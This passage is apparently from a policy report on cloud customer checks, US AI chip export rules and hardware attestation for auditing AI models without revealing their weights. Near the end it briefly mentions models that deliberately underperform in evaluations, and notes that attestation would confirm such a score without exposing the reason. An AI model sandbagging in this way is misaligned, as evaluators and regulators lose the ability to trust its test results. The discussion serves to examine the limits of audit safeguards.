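American providers would also have had to supervise their foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy cloud capacity and sell it on. If a Malaysian firm resold Amazon's cloud capacity, Amazon would have had to make sure that the firm ran its own customer identification programme and give officials a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If Amazon knew the firm had not corrected its failings, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This could have been awkward where the provider and the reseller wanted the same customers, because the provider would have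 been policing a smaller competitor.

American resellers counted as providers themselves, but they could agree with their supplier to adopt its programme. That would save a small reseller a lot of work. It would also give the reseller a reason to stay with that supplier, because switching would mean adopting another programme or writing its own.

A provider would have had to report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights. The department's definition of knowledge included deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider could not have escaped the duty that way.

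In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the investor has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, it must report the deal, even though it has a stake in the customer.

### Exemptions and costs

The Commerce Secretary could have exempted a provider from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Officials would have considered whether the provider had joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data and cooperated voluntarily with investigators. The exemption would not have covered the AI training reports, and the Secretary could have withdrawn it at any time.

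Building such a programme would be easier for a hyperscaler with a large security team than for a small hosting company. The department tried to allow for this by judging each programme against the provider's size and by expecting the consortium to share its tools with smaller members. But it refused to exempt small firms as a group, because hackers could have moved to them.

The department estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because officials did not know how many companies resold cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 providers and no American resellers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security thought most of them would not be affected.

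Officials estimated that a company would need an average of 274 hours to learn the rule and set up its programme, then 91 hours a year to update and certify it. They expected an individual identity check to take about 20 minutes. That may be realistic for a person with a passport, but tracing the owners of a foreign company through several holding companies could take much longer. A small cloud provider would also have to do much of the same set-up work as Amazon.

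### Objections from companies and researchers

The department had received 21 comments on an earlier outline in 2021. Many supported keeping records on customers, but some doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers, who could supply a false identity. Others feared that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. Several asked the department not to treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, and it agreed.

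The full proposal met stronger criticism. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized internet infrastructure firms, had "grave concerns" and found "a number of fatal flaws". The group argued that the rule would harm a wide range of companies, people who cared about their privacy and, ultimately, national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, shared the government's goal but thought the measures would be ineffective (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

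Microsoft, which had itself proposed customer checks in 2023, asked for narrower data collection. This was consistent with its earlier proposal, which concerned powerful models and sensitive uses, whereas the Commerce Department wanted information about every foreign account. Still, the request suggests that Microsoft did not expect to gain from the heaviest possible paperwork.

The civil-liberties objection is that a provider cannot find out which customers are foreign without questioning Americans too. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the rule as requiring providers to collect basic data from every prospective customer, although the draft regulation lists the full set of data only for foreign ones. Either way, Americans and foreign dissidents would probably be unable to rent servers anonymously, and American investigators could request the dissidents' records. The Commerce Department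 proposed limits on who could see the data and suggested encryption, but a provider that holds identity records for millions of people would still attract thieves.

This objection is much weaker against Egan and Heim's scheme, which would collect information only from a few companies spending tens of millions of dollars. A high threshold would be useless against hackers, though, because they can do a lot of damage with a cheap server. The Commerce Department tried to address both problems in one rule. Egan and Heim had also suggested covering both, but with light checks for ordinary customers and detailed ones only above the threshold.

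Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wanted to treat the two parts differently. They called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but advised the department not to start monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer could avoid the reports by renting from a provider in another country, and American companies would lose the business.

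### The rule's status in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. The entry in the AGORA policy database, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

The AI reports and the duties for foreign resellers came from President Biden's order, which is no longer in force. The basic identity checks came from President Trump's 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could probably still complete that part. In November 2026, the department separately used export controls to restrict some foreign customers' remote access to advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

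### Vetted access to restricted models

In 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use certain finished models. This is a different kind of customer check because it covers people who want to use a model but may never train one. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, one of the two models the company had withdrawn that month, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

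The government approved the customers for OpenAI's model. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step and said it should not become the long-term default. The administration also ran a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies access to the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after and the programme as a source of confusion. Egan and Heim's procedure would at least have given customers a list of the information they had to provide.

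By November, at least one restricted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, was available through a large cloud platform. Amazon added it to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, in a part of its cloud reserved for US government agencies and other customers with strict security requirements. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) reports that customers had to enrol and be approved before they could request access through Amazon.

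That order of events suggests that Amazon may not have done the main vetting, but it is unclear whether OpenAI, the government or both did. Another cloud provider that offers the model could accept approval from OpenAI or the government, but a customer approved by Amazon would probably have to apply again if it switched providers.

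## Export rules that favour approved or American operators

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have put duties on cloud providers directly. The department's export controls took longer to reach them. For years, officials did not count renting out a computer as exporting it, since the machine stayed in place and the customer received the results of a calculation. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

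The opinion became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips in Malaysia and use them from Beijing. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia this way (recounted in 황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

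American officials first tried to deal with this by vetting the operators who bought the chips. In 2026 they also restricted which customers those operators could serve. Both approaches made chips easier to get for some cloud companies than for others.

### Approved operators under the Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 the bureau created an advance approval for data centres abroad. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an operator might have to give officials detailed information about its customers and security, and that the host country would have to promise to keep the technology safe. Approved operators could get chips more quickly.

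The bureau built a worldwide system around this idea in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world unless an exception applied, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost no advanced chips. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota.

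A cloud company could avoid the quotas by becoming a "validated end user", meaning a buyer that the government had checked in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* distinguishes universal status, which covered data centres around the world with a single authorisation, from national status, which a company based elsewhere could seek. The main routes for sending chips to a country with a quota were:

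| Route | Who could use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal validated end user | Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners | At least 75% of the company's AI compute in those countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country |
| National validated end user | Companies based anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau | About 320,000 H100s per company in each approved country by the end of 2027 |
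| Small orders | Most other buyers | About 1,700 H100s per company a year |
| Ordinary licence | Everyone else | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, shared among all buyers |

An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States.

Under the 7 per cent limit, companies with more chips could place more of them in a country. A firm with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the three-year total available to all buyers using ordinary licences there. A firm with 20,000 H100s could have sent only 1,400, fewer than the small-order exception already allowed. Universal status was therefore worth most to the hyperscalers, although it would have limited how fast they could expand abroad.

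Applicants also needed a "credible plan to meet or demonstrated track record of meeting" standards for physical, computer and staff security, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces American trade regulations. They needed either a plan or a record on human rights as well. The company, its parent and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. The detailed requirements included FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for ordinary civilian cloud services.

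The rule accepted a plan, which helped newcomers because they did not need to have run a large data centre before. But the hyperscalers already sold services to the US government under FedRAMP High, so they had done much of the work needed to comply. The rule's headquarters requirement barred Singaporean and Emirati operators from universal status, however good their security was.

### What Oracle, Nvidia and Microsoft said

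Not all the companies likely to qualify welcomed the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote just before its release that it would be "one of the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". He objected to the 7 per cent limit and the reporting duties, and expected the rule to push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Oracle had a commercial reason to object, as it had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier.

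Nvidia profits from its chips whichever cloud company buys them, so quotas directly threatened its sales. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret.

In January 2025 Microsoft's Brad Smith said the company was confident it could comply fully with the rule's security standards, but in February he asked the Trump administration to remove the quotas and keep those standards. He said the quotas would send friendly countries to China for their AI infrastructure. Microsoft wanted to sell in those countries and was in a good position to meet the security standards.

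Some critics thought Microsoft had got the rule it wanted. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its article on the rule. These critics inferred Microsoft's influence from who would have benefited. No public evidence shows that Microsoft or another cloud provider wrote the terms of universal status, and the chip industry's complaints suggest the opposite. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its formal comments that export controls are an important security tool, but its president had protested in January that the government had rushed the rule out without meaningful industry input. Officials could still have consulted a few companies privately.

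Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so the advantage for approved operators was never tested in practice. The bureau took another 18 months to repeal the rule formally, and Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts remained valid. The security conditions for validated end users were still in the published regulations in August 2026.

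### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed one of the controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider some exports case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. The change covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because its TPP is roughly 15,800, about the same as the H100's, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second.

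The seller must show that the Chinese buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, to prevent unauthorised access to the chips over the internet. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The seller must also show that American customers have enough supply, and it may send China no more than half the quantity of a product that it sells in the United States.

This makes a know-your-customer check part of an export licence, but the company doing the checking may be a Chinese cloud provider. American officials can ask to see the provider's procedures before granting the licence. They would find it much harder to learn later whether the provider turned away a military customer, since the provider, the records and the customer could all be in China.

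Under the new policy, re-exports from a third country and exports to the overseas operations of Chinese-headquartered companies still faced a presumption of refusal, according to the text in the Federal Register. Alibaba might therefore get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou but be refused one for its own data centre in Malaysia, although until November it could still rent H200s in Malaysia from another company.

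### A licence for serving Chinese companies

The rule that ended this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out two separate licence requirements, one based on whom a data centre serves and the other on the country where the chips are going.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the operator will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule still applies if ByteDance rents through its office in Singapore.

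TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) describes the threshold as low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is far below the level at which most proposals for checking AI developers would start. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order.

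However, a threshold based on TPP is easier to apply than one based on operations, because an operator only has to count the chips it makes available and look up their specifications.

Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, because the bureau adds up the processing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Singapore and another 400 across the border in Johor. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if they are linked the total is 12.6 million, which is over the limit. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That might protect the other sites from the rule, but the company would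 lose some of the efficiency of running them all together.

The lawyers' summaries also differ in wording that could affect whether customers are counted together. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies" based in the listed countries, while Wiley Rein writes of compute provided to "an entity". If officials add up all of a data centre's Chinese customers, 80 small companies renting ten H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The operator would then have to check the ownership of customers who were each far below it.

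The licence still concerns the chips, although some news summaries say the government now treats remote access itself as an export. The rule narrows the 2009 opinion without entirely overturning it. If Dell sells servers to a Malaysian operator and knows that the operator will rent enough of them to ByteDance, Dell needs a licence. If the operator buys the servers for a local bank and later rents them to ByteDance, that change of use can also need a licence. Suppliers therefore have to ask operators who their customers are, and operators have to know enough about those customers to answer.

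Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data centres serving Chinese companies significant but contestable, so an operator that followed the 2009 opinion may want legal advice before applying for a licence.

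The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see in an online shop or social media feed. The exemption will be hard to check, because these systems can run on the same chips as a large language model. ByteDance has a very large recommender business and also develops AI models, so an operator may have little evidence beyond ByteDance's own description of the work.

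### Five countries and an exception for American companies

The other licence requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The bureau considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to China. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the seller must then file reports, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

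This exception applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud provider serving Chinese companies abroad still faces the 12 million TPP threshold, as these examples show:

| Who is buying the chips | Where | Main customers | Licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, but the seller must report |
| A Malaysian cloud provider | Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes |
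| A Dutch cloud provider | Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes |
| Amazon | Malaysia | ByteDance, using 1,000 H100s for AI training | Yes |
| A Norwegian cloud provider | Norway | Norwegian companies | No |

The first two rows show the competitive effect most clearly. Amazon and a local rival could offer the same bank the same service with equally good security, but only the local company would have to wait for a licence from Washington. It might well get one, but until then, unlike Amazon, it could not promise the bank a delivery date.

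The exception depends on a company's nationality, not its size. CoreWeave and any smaller American cloud company can use it as easily as Microsoft can. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, can't, although the Netherlands was among the 18 partners in the Diffusion Rule. Still, the hyperscalers probably gain the most, since they already have customers and data centres in these countries.

A local company can also stay in business by hosting American firms. If a Malaysian developer owns the building and Microsoft buys the chips that go into it, whether the exception applies should depend on where Microsoft is headquartered. The developer would still collect rent but lose the chance to become a cloud provider itself.

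The data-centre rule may also favour providers within the United States, because it applies to "overseas data centers". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's review of the new controls, points out that Chinese companies could legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. A Chinese company that can no longer find suitable capacity in Malaysia might therefore look for it in Virginia. Congress was considering a bill on remote access that could prevent this too.

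### What happened in the first weeks

Suppliers and banks reacted before the 90 days ended. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told customers in the region that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

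SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026) on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. Because the total includes delays, much of the business could still go ahead if licences arrive. Bloomberg found four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. It had reported no cancelled deals by late November, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). The two totals may include some of the same projects, so adding them could count those projects twice.

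Banks are worried because many of these operators depend on very few customers. DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company, earned 69 per cent of its first-half 2026 revenue from one customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance. Its two largest customers together provided 84.3 per cent. An operator like that can't easily replace its Chinese business in 90 days, even if it complies with every other part of the rule.

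These figures measure losses among companies that served Chinese customers. They do not show that Amazon, Microsoft or Google has won the business, and it is too early to expect that. Some of the demand may go to data centres in China, some may disappear, and local operators may recover part of it once they have licences. Market shares in Malaysia and Singapore over the next year or two would be better evidence of the effect of the exception for American companies than the number of postponed projects.

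### Why the rule favours American companies

The rule's official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around controls on physical chips by renting the chips abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

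There is also evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. In trade statistics, China recorded server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan recorded exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them. The figures also include ordinary servers that need no licence. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is hard to explain unless many of them contained AI chips.

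This evidence supports checks on buyers in Malaysia and Indonesia, but it does not by itself explain why having an American parent company should be enough to avoid a licence. Officials might reasonably think they can investigate an American company more easily and punish it more severely. A Singaporean company with a clean record could answer that the government should judge it by its conduct rather than its nationality.

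It is also unclear who asked for the exception. According to 황, The Information reported shortly before the rule came out that officials planned to exempt data centres run by American companies if they blocked access from China. The plan then also covered Norway and South Africa, which are not on the final list. The report does not show that a cloud provider proposed the exception. Nvidia had opposed wider controls on overseas data centres. No public evidence links Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle to the wording.

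### The GAIN AI Act

Lobbying is much better documented for the GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill that October.

Amazon and Microsoft would have been among the buyers given priority. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they did too. Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that sales to China did not leave American customers short.

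Supporters of the bill said scarce chips should go to American companies and universities before a strategic rival. The hyperscalers could agree with that and also expect to benefit, since they bought more chips than almost anyone. Their support shows they were willing to back export rules that helped them against foreign buyers, but not that they wrote this bill or had any part in the November 2026 rule.

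Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025. The January 2026 rule has a similar aim, since it requires sellers to show that exports to China will not cause shortages for American customers. But again, there is no public evidence that Amazon or Microsoft drafted this condition.

### Private agreements that do similar work

Companies can also create an approved status by contract. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had been worried about G42's links with China, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement, which they negotiated in consultation with both governments. It covers security and compliance with American and international trade rules.

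Reuters later reported that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. This gave Microsoft a role close to that of a regulator, because it would monitor how a foreign partner used American technology and could take action against that partner. The US government still controlled the export licences.

The agreement also committed G42 to running its AI applications and services on Microsoft Azure, so Microsoft was G42's investor and supplier as well as the company vouching for its security. To move to Google, G42 would have had to persuade American officials that the new arrangement was equally safe.

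In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, or their equivalent, directly to G42, so the company no longer depended wholly on Microsoft for approval. Microsoft's agreement may have helped G42 gain the US government's trust, which G42 could then use to get its own hardware.

In 2026 Nvidia reportedly also used its position as a supplier to cap the share of revenue its cloud customers could earn from China. Any strict cap would barely affect a hyperscaler with customers all over the world, but it would be very hard to meet for an operator that relied on one Chinese tenant as heavily as DayOne does.

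Such a limit could protect Nvidia from accusations that it ignores where its chips end up. It also gives Nvidia a say in its customers' business that no law requires it to have. An operator that loses an export licence can ask the government to reconsider, while one that Nvidia refuses to supply can try to negotiate with Nvidia or buy from AMD or another chipmaker. If it switches, it would have to adapt its software, and the new chips may need an export licence too.

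## How hardware attestation works and what it can prove about AI

Customer checks and export rules rely on facts a provider can observe without seeing the customer's work, such as who rents the chips and for how long. Those facts don't show whether a developer ran a particular safety test, but Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing might one day prove that a test was run. Researchers have since shown that it can do this for a small model, and the hardware for testing larger models is on sale.

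### Memory the operator cannot read

Companies routinely encrypt data stored on disks and sent across networks. But a processor has to work on readable data, so a model's weights and its users' questions normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory. On a rented server, the provider's system software or someone with physical access to the machine can read them there, as Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

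In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the cloud provider's software never receives. It decrypts the data only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment or, in some products, an enclave. The provider can still switch the machine off, but its software should not be able to change the program unnoticed.

Early versions protected one program at a time and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, the self-contained share of a server that a customer rents. Nvidia offers similar protection on its H100 and B200 graphics chips (GPUs), which large models need to run at a practical speed. But a GPU can't provide the full protection alone. According to Intel (2026), a protected virtual machine on the main processor has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted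 channel between the two.

Attestation lets the customer check that the protection is on and that the right program is inside. Without it, the customer would have to take the provider's word for both, and the protection would not help much.

### One attestation, step by step

The usual names for the parties in attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, or RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. It defines roles and messages but not the details of the protocol.

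| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its hardware and software | A protected virtual machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce that evidence | The chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known good values | The chipmaker, or the author of the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and issues a result | A service from Microsoft, Google or Intel |
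| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A server that holds decryption keys |

One company can take several of these roles. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server but won't hand over the weights until it knows what software is there. The procedure would go like this:

1. In the factory, the chipmaker gives the chip a secret signing key, or has the chip generate one. It then issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can recognise the chip's signature.
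2. When the server starts, permanent code in the hardware measures the first piece of software before running it. That piece measures the next one, and so on up to the program that will handle the model.
3. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurements match the reference values. It then signs a result.
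6. The developer's key server reads the result and, if satisfied, releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

Each measurement is the software's fingerprint, or hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Many systems combine the fingerprints into a running value:

new value = H(old value ‖ next measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings of data end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a verifier can detect a change to any of them by comparing one number. Nobody can work backwards from that number to the software.

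The nonce prevents the server from replaying an old report from when it was running approved software, but a new report can still contain old measurements. If a server loaded its program on Monday and signs a report on Friday, the report may contain Monday's measurements. It might then show no sign of an attacker who exploited a flaw to take over the approved program on Wednesday. Birkholz and colleagues therefore make the signer responsible for ensuring that older values are still accurate.

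The reference values must also be kept up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a funding body could use attestation when AI assesses its applications. In that design, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list of approved software is. A verifier with an old list might accept a version with a known security flaw.

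Results can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and can show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to a verifier. A developer that answered to several regulators would probably prefer the passport model, but each regulator would have to trust the verifier that issued the result, whereas a background check would let each regulator choose its own verifier.

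### Testing a model without revealing its weights

In an AI audit, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret from outsiders, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret from the developer, who could train the model to answer them. A regulator may not fully trust either party. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system for this situation, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

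The auditor and regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. A fresh enclave then starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys, keeping the secret one inside. It produces an attestation that covers both the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor check this attestation and use the public key to encrypt the model and the test, which only the enclave can decrypt.

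The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases a single overall score and requests a second attestation:

attestation = signature over [H(model), H(test code), H(test questions), score, measurements of the enclave]

A public log stores this record. Without seeing the weights, the regulator can tell that the model with a particular fingerprint got a particular score on the agreed test. Anyone can also rebuild the enclave's software from the published instructions and confirm that its fingerprint matches.

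This would still let a developer pass the test with a cautious model and sell access to a different one. Schnabl and colleagues added a third stage to prevent that. When the developer offers a model to users, another enclave compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and runs the model only if they match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the user's question, the answer, the model and its audit score. This works only if the developer serves users through such enclaves and somebody looks at the attestations.

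The researchers tried the system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using three standard tests of 500 prompts each. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors without a GPU, and had to compress the model to fit. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
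| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it matches the cost gap between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The enclave was about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary processor with the same number of cores, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price.

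### Overheads on AI chips

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU testing. More recent measurements suggest that the penalty can be much smaller. Asad and Grunseid ran the same AI workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
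| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running models with standard, unadapted software | 30–40% in the worst cases |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The delay comes from encrypting the commands and data that travel to the GPU and between GPUs, while the GPU's calculations are hardly any slower. In one experiment, a program sent 181 separate commands for each step of generating text, and encryption made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and sent them as a bundle, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results.

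Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared like with like and reported the bad configurations as well as the good. Their results also fit those in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, which puts the overhead at under 7 per cent for running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

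Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes, but that time hardly matters for a test lasting several hours. They also did not measure traffic between servers, which matters a great deal for training the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which considers both regulation and treaties, judged attestation better suited to limited tests than to whole training runs, mainly because protected GPUs could not yet work together. The eight-GPU results show that they now can, but eight is still very few for a whole training run.

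For example, the 100-day training run described earlier would need about 29,000 H100s, or roughly 3,600 eight-GPU servers. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a verifier would have to handle thousands of reports. The developer would also need to prove that all these servers worked on the same run and that no others contributed to it.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

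If the hardware is sound, an audit like the Cambridge one proves that a genuine chip ran a particular program on a particular model and set of questions, and that the program produced the reported score. This is much better evidence than a PDF from the developer. It would also expose honest mistakes, such as publishing the score of an earlier version.

Attestation does not prove that the test was good. A badly designed test for biological weapons knowledge could miss dangerous abilities, and the hardware would still sign the reassuring score. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Attestation would confirm such a model's low score without revealing the reason for it.

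The fingerprint identifies one exact set of weights, so if a developer adjusts the model even slightly after the audit, the fingerprint changes and the old result no longer applies. This helps detect a substituted model but is awkward for companies that update their models often. A regulator would have to decide which changes required a new test. Compression raises a similar problem, because the Cambridge system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but someone still has to judge whether the two behave alike. In the Cambridge experiment, the compressed model scored about seven percentage points lower on the knowledge test, although other settings also differed.

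Attestation covers only the machines that take part. A developer could submit one model for testing and keep a more powerful one on other servers, or report on 8,000 chips and omit another 2,000. To find the unreported machines, a regulator would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or a cloud provider's billing records. Attestation complements the record keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed, but can't replace it.

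Researchers are also applying attestation to other claims about AI. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) concerns evidence that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, ran behind a stated safety filter. The paper also cites work that attests to models' accuracy and fairness. These researchers favour attestation partly because the main alternative, a mathematical technique called zero-knowledge proof, needs far more computing. But proof that a safety filter ran would not show that it caught everything it should.

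### Who holds the keys, the verifier and the machine

The main commercial services differ in how they divide these roles:

| Service | Whose root key | Who runs the verifier | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | AMD's or Intel's, for protected virtual machines and enclaves | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Google Confidential Space | Intel's on TDX machines; AMD machines rely on a virtual security chip from Google | Google, or Intel if the customer chooses | Google |
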